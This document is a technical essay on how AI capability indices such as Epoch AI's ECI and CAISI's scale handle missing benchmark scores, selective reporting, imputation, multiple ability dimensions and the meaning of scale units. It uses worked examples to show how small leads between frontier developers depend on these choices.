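Anthropic's own version of the ECI comes close to the case of two weakly connected groups. It combines Epoch AI's public data, which supply most of the models, with Anthropic's internal results. Anthropic described the method in April 2026 in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It calls the connection between internal and external scores "sparse" because few tests and models overlap. Comparisons between Claude models can use many shared internal tests, but an estimated lead over OpenAI would depend on those few overlaps. Anthropic uses the index to check whether its own progress is speeding up, which is less demanding than comparing developers.

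As on the public scale, scores change with each refit. In June, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a score of 161.3. In July, Opus 5 scored 162.1, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a blog post on the next system card. By September, Anthropic's scores for the two were 159.5 and 160.7. Both scores had fallen by more than a point although the models had not changed, but Opus 5 was still about a point ahead. A shift that two models share barely affects the gap between them, but it could matter a great deal in a comparison with a model outside the group.

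The public ECI ranked the two in the opposite order. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Differences this small are well within the error of either index, so neither order is reliable.

Anthropic's newest models are also the hardest to score precisely. In September it gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.0, which extends almost twice as far above the score as below it. This is probably because most of the benchmarks are too easy to show how far the model's ability exceeds their difficulty, a problem Anthropic had described in April. New models also have fewer results. Anthropic lists n = 46 for Mythos 5.1 and n = 97 for Mythos 5, presumably the number of benchmark results behind each score.

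Even these intervals may be too narrow. Anthropic refits the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. The refits share most of their data, so their results are similar. For a simple average, this method gives a spread half as large as the true standard error from the choice of benchmarks. Unless Anthropic corrects for this, the real uncertainty could be about twice what it reports. Anthropic considers the selection of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

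### When blanks cause bias

Longer intervals are an honest result of missing data. A worse problem is bias, and whether blanks cause it depends on why they are blank. Statisticians use three categories, which go back to Donald Rubin's work in 1976:

- Scores are **missing completely at random** if the reason has nothing to do with any score, known or unknown. A crashed server is an example.
- Scores are **missing at random** if the reason depends only on information that the table contains. For example, a tester may skip a hard maths test for every model that failed an easier one. The name is confusing, because these blanks follow a clear pattern.
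- Scores are **missing not at random** if the reason depends on the missing score itself, even among models whose recorded results are the same. This happens when a developer runs a test, dislikes the result and doesn't publish it.

A latent model can handle the scores missing because of the server crash and the skipped maths test, as long as its curve fits the scores well. Averaging the available scores can be very misleading even when the missing scores are due to a crash, as Pine's 22-point lead shows.

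Withholding bad results biases both methods. Suppose a developer runs many tests whose capability readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 ECI points, and publishes the better half. The published readings will be 2.4 points too high on average, which is two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Running twice as many tests and still publishing the better half would narrow the interval but leave the bias unchanged. If all developers are equally selective, most of the bias cancels out of the leads between them, because the tests look easier. The leads are distorted when some developers are more selective than others.

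Cost and timing are the less harmful reasons for missing scores. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* reports that a question about faulty data tables from the benchmark BIG-Bench Extra Hard costs 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions from MMLU. Testers also rarely run old models on new benchmarks. These missing scores depend mostly on prices and release dates, so they cause little bias, but they leave few links between old and new models.

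Scores missing because of limited access are harder to deal with. The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public. They could test Fable 5, but its safeguards refused some prompts. Testers had to choose between counting a refusal as a failure, which treats a missing score as a zero, and letting the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answered in its place on about 8% of the tasks in the index, so the score is for a mixture of two models.

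In cybersecurity, the mixture is almost entirely the older model. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1 intervened in all of its cyber tests, which left the model's cyber performance nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, so outsiders may lack a score because it would be high. Such scores are also missing not at random, but unlike selective publication, this makes a developer look weaker.

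Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers report selectively or train for particular benchmarks. They divided benchmarks from 2024 or later into two sets, nine on which a major developer had published a result and ten on which none had. They then estimated the models' capabilities from each set, with one benchmark in both sets as an anchor, and repeated this with different anchors.

Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report, or about 2.9 points on the public ECI scale. Random splits of the benchmarks gave a difference at least that large about 22% of the time, so the result could be chance. That is weak reassurance about selective reporting, though, because 2.9 points is more than many leads at the frontier. The result is also an average over all models, so it can't show whether one developer reports more selectively than another.

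When Ho and colleagues had several results for a model under different test settings, they kept only the highest in their table. This adds a small selection effect in favour of models that people have tested in many ways.

### Inclusion rules and new hard tests

Anyone building an index also has to decide which models have enough scores to include. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues included only models with scores on more than three benchmarks. With a looser rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models got implausibly high or low ones. The researchers also left out agents built for a single benchmark, such as the many systems tuned for SWE-Bench Verified. These agents rarely have scores on other benchmarks that would link them to the rest, and their results would exaggerate the underlying model's general capability.

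Epoch AI now requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. If a model qualifies, Epoch keeps all of its scores, including those outside that range. Under the old rule, four scores of 98% or 99% on easy tests were enough, although they would show only that the model was above a certain level.

Four useful scores can still leave a capability estimate imprecise. On benchmarks with a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1, four scores of 50% would give a standard error of 2 points, and four scores of 90% would give 3.3, even if the benchmarks' difficulties were known exactly. A model that only just qualifies can therefore appear to lead or trail by several points through luck. The rule can also temporarily exclude a very strong new model that nearly saturates the older tests but still fails the hardest ones, so a developer's highest-rated model in the index may not be its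 most capable.

Hard new benchmarks help with this, but an index often overestimates their difficulty at first. Suppose the best result on a new test is 2%, from a model with an ECI of 150. The test's difficulty is 169 if its slope is 0.2, but 189 if its slope is 0.1. Scores this low hardly help to determine which slope is right.

If the actual score is 2%, a prediction of 0% adds 0.0004 to the error in a least-squares fit, while a prediction of 10% adds 0.0064, or 16 times as much. Scores this low therefore rule out a much easier test but not a much harder one, so the estimated difficulty tends to be too high.

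Overestimating a new test's difficulty can exaggerate a developer's lead. Suppose one developer's model is the first to score 30% on the test. The fit estimates the model's capability relative to the test's difficulty, so if the difficulty is set 10 points too high, the capability implied by that score is also 10 points too high. The new score corrects part of the error, and the model's results on other tests limit the effect. Still, the lead may shrink once other models do well on the test and the publisher refits the scale.

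### Filling in scores by imputation

Imputation means replacing a missing score with an estimate. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and imputed its score of 32%. Item response theory makes this possible because testers can estimate each task's difficulty from other models' results. They then estimate the new model's capability from the tasks it attempted, predict its chance of solving each of the others, and average the results.

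If the capability estimate uses tasks from all domains, the imputed score will be based on the model's general ability and could hide a real strength or weakness in hacking. Using only the cyber tasks avoids this but leaves less data. CAISI doesn't say which approach it used or how many tasks it ran. With 60 tasks, a plain average would have a standard error of 6 percentage points.

The estimate matters because CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber test among the nine that CAISI reports. With the five domains weighted equally, it makes up 20% of a model's average, three times as much as each of the three maths tests. If DeepSeek's true score were 46%, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Opus's lead over DeepSeek on this average would fall from 7.7 points to 4.9. If it were 20%, the lead would grow to 10.1. GPT-5.5's 20-point lead is safer, since it would still be 17 points if DeepSeek scored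 46%.

CAISI's fitted scale should depend less on the imputed score, because the fit can use only the tasks that DeepSeek attempted. It also includes older cyber tests, though more tests would be better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, so an error in any one of them should affect the result less. However, most of the fifteen measure how well models build exploits, so the index covers a narrower range of skills than one would expect from that many benchmarks.

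*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* provides the best evidence on how well such predictions work. Its dataset, WILD, has no missing scores because 65 AI models answered all 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. The researchers could hide some of these scores and check their predictions against them. They fitted an item response model with several abilities to 55 of the AI models, then gave it a few answers from each of the other ten. An algorithm chose each new question based on the AI model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, the method predicted the ten models' scores on 112 tasks where their answers were still hidden, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6 points.

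They also had the algorithm prefer informative questions that use few tokens, which cut the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Such methods make cost a weaker excuse for leaving cells empty.

An error of 7 points on DeepSeek's cyber score would change its five-domain average by only 1.4 points, which is small compared with GPT-5.5's 20-point lead but enough to reverse a close contest. CAISI's task was also harder in some ways. The WILD researchers had complete results for their 55 reference models and chose the ten test models at random, so the test models were mostly no stronger than the reference models. A new frontier model may be better than every model in the table, in which case the fit has to extrapolate. The WILD researchers also left reasoning models out of the main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them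 too. The blanks in WILD were harmless because an algorithm chose the questions using answers it had already seen. The experiment therefore can't show how well imputation would work if developers had hidden their worst results.

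## Whether one dimension is enough

Predicting a missing score from a model's other scores works only if the scores have something in common. The ECI and CAISI's scale both assume that the scores have exactly one thing in common, the model's capability. A model's scores can deviate a lot from those its capability predicts, but its deviation on one benchmark must not help to predict its deviation on another, a condition psychometricians call local independence. A model may do unexpectedly well on one coding benchmark by luck, but if it does so on every coding benchmark, it has an ability that the single number leaves out.

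The assumption of a single dimension also implies that all benchmarks rank the models in the same order, apart from noise, because the expected score on every benchmark rises with capability.

### How to test the assumption

One test is to compare actual scores with those the model predicts. Ho and colleagues found that their fit explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. That is a good fit, but a second ability could still account for some of the remaining variation.

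Principal component analysis, which can also supply the weights for an index, looks for it. After the weighted sum that varies most between models, it finds a second one that captures most of what is left. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If twelve benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.79, the first principal component explains 81% of the variance. Shares from different studies aren't directly comparable, because fewer benchmarks produce a larger share at the same correlation. Even with five unrelated benchmarks, each component would explain about 20%.

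Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components are real. They keep a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in 95% of random tables of the same size. This rule can easily miss a second dimension when the first is very strong. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models on five benchmarks, which gives a total variance of 5 units. The first component accounted for 4.5 units, leaving only about 0.5 for all the others together. A second component needed 1.48 to pass, so the test couldn't have found one.

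Principal component analysis can also produce a second dimension when capability has only one. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases, so easy benchmarks rise first and level off while hard ones are still near zero. Because the method assumes linear relationships, it can separate the easy benchmarks from the hard ones. In Krakauer's data, the second component has GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval at one end, and competition mathematics and expert-level science at the other. Krakauer interprets this as a contrast between execution and reasoning, but it could equally reflect the benchmarks' difficulty. Converting scores to log-odds before the analysis removes much of the curve's effect.

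Krakauer also removed the first component and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and took this as a sign that skills trade off against each other. But removing the first component here is almost the same as subtracting each model's average, which makes its five scores add up to zero. This constraint alone makes the mean correlation about −0.25.

Held-out prediction, as in the WILD experiment, avoids most of these problems. Researchers hide some of the scores, predict them with one dimension and then with several, and see which predictions are closer to the real scores. An extra dimension that only fits noise makes the predictions worse.

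### The evidence for a general factor

Benchmarks largely agree with one another. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the figure was similar whether or not both were in the same category.

Studies of very different datasets have found one dominant component. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), report a general factor that explains 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in typical studies of human intelligence. They thought the similarity of their tests might have inflated the figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis. In the WILD dataset, the first component explains almost 70%, though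 *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* reports that up to three components pass parallel analysis.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto had used this regularity in 2024. They reduced a fixed set of standard benchmarks to a few principal components and used these to predict how models would do on other tasks, including agentic ones. But they kept more than one component. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) that the second emphasised mathematics and coding and the third mainly programming.

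Studies differ on how many further factors there are. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and Aviya Maimon and colleagues have since found eight. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to studies covering too narrow a range of abilities and tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data.

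### Models that improve together

A strong first component doesn't require a shared ability. Suppose coding and mathematics are unrelated abilities, but developers improve both every year. Old models will be bad at both and new ones good at both, so coding and mathematics scores will be highly correlated.

If release date explains 60% of the variation on each of ten benchmarks and the remaining variation is unrelated across benchmarks, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.6 and the first component explains 64% of the variance, about as much as Ilić and Gignac found. The 60% is realistic, since release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on Krakauer's five benchmarks.

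Researchers can remove the trend by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing what is left. In Krakauer's data, this lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. If the skills were unrelated, a table that small would rarely give a share above about 41%, so models that are better at one skill than their release date predicts tend to be better at others too. Zhu did the same with 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no fall. Zhu notes that the adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because their developers found better methods.

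Comparing models from the same period is a more direct check. Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising. It could also be due to chance, since each group has only seven models, or to older benchmarks becoming saturated. Only four models released after September 2024 had enough scores, which is too few to test anything.

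Groups like these still contain models of very different strength. The leading developers' best models are much closer together, which weakens the case for one dimension where people look for leads. Suppose, for example, that general capability has a standard deviation of 10 ECI points across a whole table of models, and that each model's strength in a particular field differs from its general capability with a standard deviation of 3 points. General capability accounts for 100/109, or 92%, of the variation in field-level ability. Among a few frontier models whose general capability has a standard deviation of only 2 points, it accounts for 4/13, or 31%. The share falls because these models differ less in general capability, not because they are more specialised.

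Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its correlations. Its data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. If a benchmark covers only recent models, its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

### Claudiness

In 2025, Greg Burnham examined the data behind the ECI in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component explained about half of the variance and gave positive weights to all the benchmarks listed, none of which dominated. The second component was of borderline significance. Its largest positive weights were on agentic benchmarks such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and its largest negative weights were on the vision benchmarks VideoMME and VPCT and the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

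Burnham first described this component as good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on it were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

Burnham's method may exaggerate the pattern, because he filled each empty cell with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, the filled-in scores make the family look more uniform than it is.

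Other evidence supports the same conclusion, however. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that Claude models in most generations had scored above their general ECI on software engineering. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general ECI in that subject.

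Zeng and Papailiopoulos assembled a separate table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and four of the top five models on their second factor are also Claude models. Competition mathematics is again at the opposite end, but this factor differs somewhat from the earlier one because agentic search tasks are there too, when one might have expected them at Claude's end. The top Claude models are from 2024 and 2025 and some of the benchmarks at the other end are from 2026, so the factor may partly separate older models from newer ones.

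A second dimension also improves predictions. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores from their table, two factors predicted the hidden scores best, and adding more made the errors larger. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of paid or agentic work from the other benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, so the factors captured about a sixth of what the average missed. Three factors did better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. In the WILD data, estimating several abilities predicted about as well as estimating one after 16 adaptively chosen questions, and better on every task after 128.

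Burnham offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and didn't also get exceptional results in mathematics. The difference matters for an index when a developer changes its priorities. In a contingent world, a company that stopped working on mathematics could keep a high index score because of its coding results, but that score would no longer be a good guide to its models' mathematical ability.

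### Models with several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory gives each AI model several abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Each benchmark has a loading on each ability, k₁, k₂ and so on, which sets how much that ability counts:

expected score = σ(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + … − d)

Here d sets how hard the benchmark is. Two models can now rank in opposite orders on two benchmarks, even without noise, if one benchmark depends mostly on θ₁ and the other mostly on θ₂. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, as in a weighted average.

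With more than one dimension, the scores don't determine what the abilities are. Suppose an AI model has a coding ability of 6 and a maths ability of 2. One could equally say that it has a general ability of 4 and a lean toward coding of 2, since 4 + 2 = 6 and 4 − 2 = 2. Both descriptions predict the same scores if the loadings are changed to match. *SkillEval* (2026) considers multidimensional models less suitable for reliable evaluation, both for this reason and because their dimensions are hard to interpret.

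A Bayesian version of the ECI, built outside Epoch AI in 2026, measures four abilities instead of one. It includes people as test-takers, in nine groups from average humans to committees of experts. People are the clearest case against a single scale because most find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

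Only 6% of the table had scores, and the average test-taker had about six, from which the fit had to estimate four abilities. Its builders therefore added assumptions:

- All loadings are positive. This rules out an axis like the lean toward coding, on which maths benchmarks would have negative loadings.
- An expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee at least as good as its members.
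- Each new release in a model family is probably better than the last, by more if more time has passed, though the data can overrule this.

With only the first assumption, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. Adding the order of the human groups didn't fix this, but adding the model families did. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on one axis. With three axes instead of four, the runs again gave different results.

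The axes take their names from the benchmarks that define them. Fluid Intelligence covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, and Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning covers tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath. Agentic Capabilities covers long practical tasks, and Legacy QA covers old question-answering tests.

The four-axis version predicts scores much better than a single axis. To test this, the builders left some scores out of the fit, then added up the logarithms of the probabilities the fit gave them. Four axes beat one by about 1,000 on this total, with a standard error of 33, and most of that gain remained without the assumptions about people and model families. But the comparison included people and the puzzles they find easy, where a single axis was bound to do badly, so the gain for AI models alone is probably smaller.

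With four abilities, developers no longer have a single ranking. One developer leads outright only if its best model is ahead on all four axes, and otherwise someone has to choose how to weight the axes. Nobody has run the old tests that define Legacy QA on frontier models, so those models' positions on that axis come from the priors. A developer's lead on Legacy QA would therefore come from an assumption about its model family.

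### When the mix of tests decides

Consider two invented models, Willow and Yew, whose true abilities in two fields are as follows, in ECI points:

| Model | Coding | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow | 164 | 156 | 160 |
| Yew | 156 | 164 | 160 |

If coding benchmarks have a share w of the influence on a one-dimensional index, Willow's lead is approximately

8w − 8(1 − w) = 16w − 8

| Coding benchmarks | Maths benchmarks | Willow's lead |
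|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | −3.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.8 |

The calculation gives each benchmark equal influence. Replacing one maths benchmark with a coding benchmark changes the lead by 1.6 points, equivalent to about six weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

More data doesn't help if the mix stays the same. With 60 coding and 40 maths benchmarks, the lead is still 1.6 points, but the interval around it is much narrower, so an index that assumes one dimension would show Willow ahead with a high level of confidence. The interval covers only the uncertainty about the lead under this mix, and the scores can't establish that 60 to 40 is the right mix.

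### One number as a summary

A single number can be defended even if capability has several dimensions. Its defenders can argue that if a reader will remember only one thing about a model, general capability is the best choice, and the evidence supports them. In Zhu's data, three factors still left most of what a single average missed unexplained. The alternatives also vary between studies, which have found two, three, four and eight dimensions under different names. Ranking models by a profile also requires combining its scores into one number.

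This argument is convincing for long-run progress and large gaps. If one model is 20 points ahead of another, a difference of a few points between fields won't change which is better. The argument is much weaker for comparing two developers' best models in the same month, where the general gap may be a point or two and the differences between fields are as large or larger. Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of what distinguishes models, but that leaderboards should still report the benchmarks separately.

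Reporting the lead in each field would let readers see whether an overall lead depends on the mix of fields, since no mix can reverse a lead that holds in every field. Willow leads by 8 points in coding but trails by 8 in maths, so its 1.6-point overall lead depends on the mix.

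## What a point on the scale means

Even if everyone agreed on the mix of tests, a lead would still be a difference between two scores, and comparing differences makes sense only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order, so the winner may be a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up. Celsius temperature is an interval scale. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same step as from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Length is a ratio scale. It has a true zero, so a 2-metre plank is twice as long as a 1-metre one.

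None of the three capability indices has a true zero. The zero point is arbitrary on the ECI and CAISI's scale, so a model with an ECI of 165 isn't "10% more capable" than one at 150.

The Artificial Analysis index also lacks a zero point for capability. On most of its tests, a zero means that the model solved nothing, but a model that fails every hard task may still be good at school maths. Its points aren't equal steps in capability either. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, points out that the number of correct answers isn't an interval scale of ability when questions differ in difficulty. A model may get from 40% to 50% by solving easy questions but have to solve hard ones to reach 60%. The index can therefore at best rank models by capability. Truong and Koyejo would call this scoring rather than measuring. The height of mercury in a thermometer is also a score,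 but people can treat it as a measurement of temperature because they know how heat expands mercury.

CAISI defines the points on its scale by the odds of solving a task. Epoch AI calls the ECI "linear" and says that a jump from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

### What one point is worth

On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, as in chess ratings. One unit of capability in the 1PL formula is therefore about 174 points. A gap of 460 points, which is a size that occurs in CAISI's evaluations, multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. What that means in percentages depends on the task:

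| Trailing model's chance | Leading model's chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

A given gap in ECI points doesn't correspond to a fixed gap in benchmark scores, because benchmarks differ in slope. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 170, models at 174 and 169 should score 58% and 48% if the slope is 0.08, like WeirdML's, a gap of about 10 percentage points. If the slope is 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, they should score 70% and 45%, a gap of about 25 points.

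Another way to interpret ECI points is through the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

On the Artificial Analysis index, a point is one hundredth of the maximum weighted score. A 5-point lead could mean that one model solves 44 more of the 132 FrontierCode tasks and scores the same on every other test. It could also mean a lead of 5 percentage points on eight of the tests and 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase.

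### The argument for equal intervals

A scale for weight can have equal intervals because people can combine objects. For example, two 1-kilogram lumps of clay balance one 2-kilogram lump. Nobody can combine the capabilities of two AI models this way, but in 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed another way to get equal intervals, called conjoint measurement. Perline, Wright and Wainer's *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* argues that the Rasch model, which CAISI uses, is a practical version of it.

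Differences in capability can be compared by trading them off against differences in task difficulty. If one model has the same chance of success on a hard task as a second model has on an easier one, the first model's lead exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. If a third model's lead over a fourth makes up for the same extra difficulty, the two leads are equal. This argument needs only a comparison of chances, not a formula for the item response curve, but the leads must come out equal whichever pair of tasks is used.

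Real results can fail this requirement even when every task ranks the models in the same order. These are the chances of three invented models, in percent:

| Model | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acacia | 65 | 60 | 42 |
| Hawthorn | 55 | 45 | 40 |
| Poplar | 50 | 35 | 20 |

1. Acacia does better on Y (60) than Hawthorn does on X (55), so its lead over Hawthorn is larger than the step in difficulty from X to Y.
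2. Hawthorn does better on Z (40) than Poplar does on Y (35), so its lead over Poplar is larger than the step from Y to Z.
3. Adding these up, Acacia's lead over Poplar should be larger than the step from X to Z, and Acacia should do better on Z than Poplar does on X.

Acacia scores 42 on Z, however, and Poplar scores 50 on X. If chances depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, no set of capabilities and difficulties can produce this table, whatever the shape of the curve. The table violates a condition that psychometricians call double cancellation. Because data can violate this condition, they can contradict a claim of equal intervals. Ballou notes that an extended version of the theory also covers tasks with different slopes, so the argument could in principle support the ECI too.

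The check is hard to carry out because testers see successes and failures, not the underlying chances. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) describes a Bayesian method that allows for this noise. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* notes that researchers often assume interval scales but rarely verify them. It studies such checks with 250 and 1,000 test-takers, while CAISI has 35. Neither CAISI's July report nor Epoch AI's account of its own method describes such a check. A failed check might not matter much in practice, though. In a dissertation, Domingue (2012) found that fitting the Rasch model to some unsuitable data squeezes the lower end of the scale, but the distortions were small in simulations of how schools use test scores.

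### Stretching the scale

A good fit can't establish that the intervals are equal. If someone replaces every capability with an increasing function of it and changes the curve to match, all the predictions stay the same. For example, with A = e^θ for capability and D = e^δ for difficulty, CAISI's formula becomes

p = A / (A + D)

Suppose two invented developers, Holly and Linden, each release a model one year and a better one the next:

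| Model | Capability θ | Capability A | Chance on a task with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holly, first year | 1.0 | 2.7 | 50% |
| Linden, first year | −0.5 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Holly, second year | 3.0 | 20.1 | 88% |
| Linden, second year | 2.0 | 7.4 | 73% |

Both scales rank the four models in the same order and give each model the same chance of success on every task. But Holly's lead over Linden falls from 1.5 to 1.0 on the θ scale and rises from 2.1 to 12.7 on the A scale, so whether Linden is catching up depends on the scale.

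Some statements about leads depend only on the order in which a scale ranks the models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Two models that are level on one scale are also level on the other, so this six-month lag doesn't depend on the unit. If someone instead estimates a lag from a trend line between releases, the estimate depends at least a little on the unit.

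Psychometricians have long known about this freedom. *Some Latent Trait Models*, a 1968 chapter by Allan Birnbaum, explains that the curve of any single question is a convention that defines the ability scale. The curves of all other questions are then matters of fact. *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (Lord, 1974) describes six sets of test data in which harder questions tended to have steeper slopes. Lord removed this "unpleasant situation" by transforming the scale. The formula that Lord published a year later makes the step from 1 to 2 on the old scale about twice as long as the step from −1 to 0. Lord saw "no firm basis" for preferring the old scale to the new one.

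The psychologist Joel Michell went further in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), accusing the field of never seriously testing whether abilities are quantities and of ignoring this failure. *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004) applied the charge to item response theory. If test-takers solved every task below their ability and none above it, their results would give only an order. All the information about distances comes from the pattern of exceptions, whose shape psychometricians assume. Michell objected that they derive "what they want most (measures) from what they know least", the shape of those exceptions.

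Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. An item response model assumes that ability is a quantity, but it also makes other assumptions, such as a single dimension and a logistic curve, and psychometricians often reject the whole set because the model fits badly. Michell answered that textbooks attribute a bad fit to the other assumptions and never to the one about quantity. Michell also cited data from an attribute that was only ordinal, yet fitted such a model almost perfectly. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, concluded that psychometricians had still not faced the problem.

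Michell's side has the better argument about AI indices on the narrower question of the unit. CAISI justifies its 1PL model partly by how well the model predicts, but the version with A and D predicts exactly as well.

Equal distances on the transformed scale no longer make up for equal steps in difficulty, but Ballou points out that another scale can have equal intervals of something else. In Ballou's example, a measurement theorist scales a firm's workers by trading them off against the machines they use, and an engineer with a stopwatch measures the share of time each one works. One scale is the logarithm of the other. Both have equal intervals, so the firm has to decide which property it cares about. The ECI and METR's time horizon seem to be related similarly, since equal steps on the ECI correspond to equal ratios of task length, not equal numbers of hours.

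Few people seem to mean log-odds when they talk about ability. Ballou showed colleagues and graduate students seven easy maths questions and seven hard ones. One pupil could answer two of the easy questions, and another could answer two of the hard ones. Ballou asked which pupil would have to learn more maths to answer all seven in their set. Under the Rasch model, both would need the same increase in ability. Only 15 of the 108 respondents agreed, while 47 chose the pupil with the hard questions. A reader who hears that two leads are equally large may likewise imagine something the scale doesn't measure.

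### Near the ceiling

In an average of scores, a lead shrinks as models approach the top of a test, even if the difference in capability stays the same. Suppose two models score 60% and 50% on a test with a weight of 15% and equally difficult tasks. The gap adds 1.5 points to the leader's advantage on the index. If both developers then improve their models by 2 units of capability, the scores rise to 92% and 88%, and the gap adds only about 0.5 points. The trailing developer seems to have closed two-thirds of the gap, although the difference in capability hasn't changed.

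Log-odds undo this compression. In CAISI's July results, GPT-5.5 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 5 percentage points on each of the two science benchmarks. If all the questions in each benchmark were equally difficult, the gap on FrontierScience (79% to 74%) would equal 53 CAISI points and the gap on GPQA-Diamond (96% to 90%) would equal 141. Stretching gaps near the top makes sense because a model that fails 1% of the time instead of 5% makes a fifth as many mistakes, which matters to anyone who relies on it. But log-odds also stretch the error. Based on CAISI's standard errors, the gap is uncertain by about 41 points on FrontierScience and 74 on GPQA-Diamond.

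The stretching becomes extreme on saturated tests. On the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME, Mythos Preview scored 99.5% and GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%. The difference is about a quarter of one problem, no larger than its standard error. By the same calculation, it would equal 180 CAISI points, as much as raising a PortBench score from 42% to 67%. CAISI's fit combines many benchmarks, so this one has little effect on the gap between the two models. The risk is greater when the best models have nearly saturated most of the tests, because their leads then depend on the few tasks they still fail, and some of those may be faulty.

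### Straight lines over time

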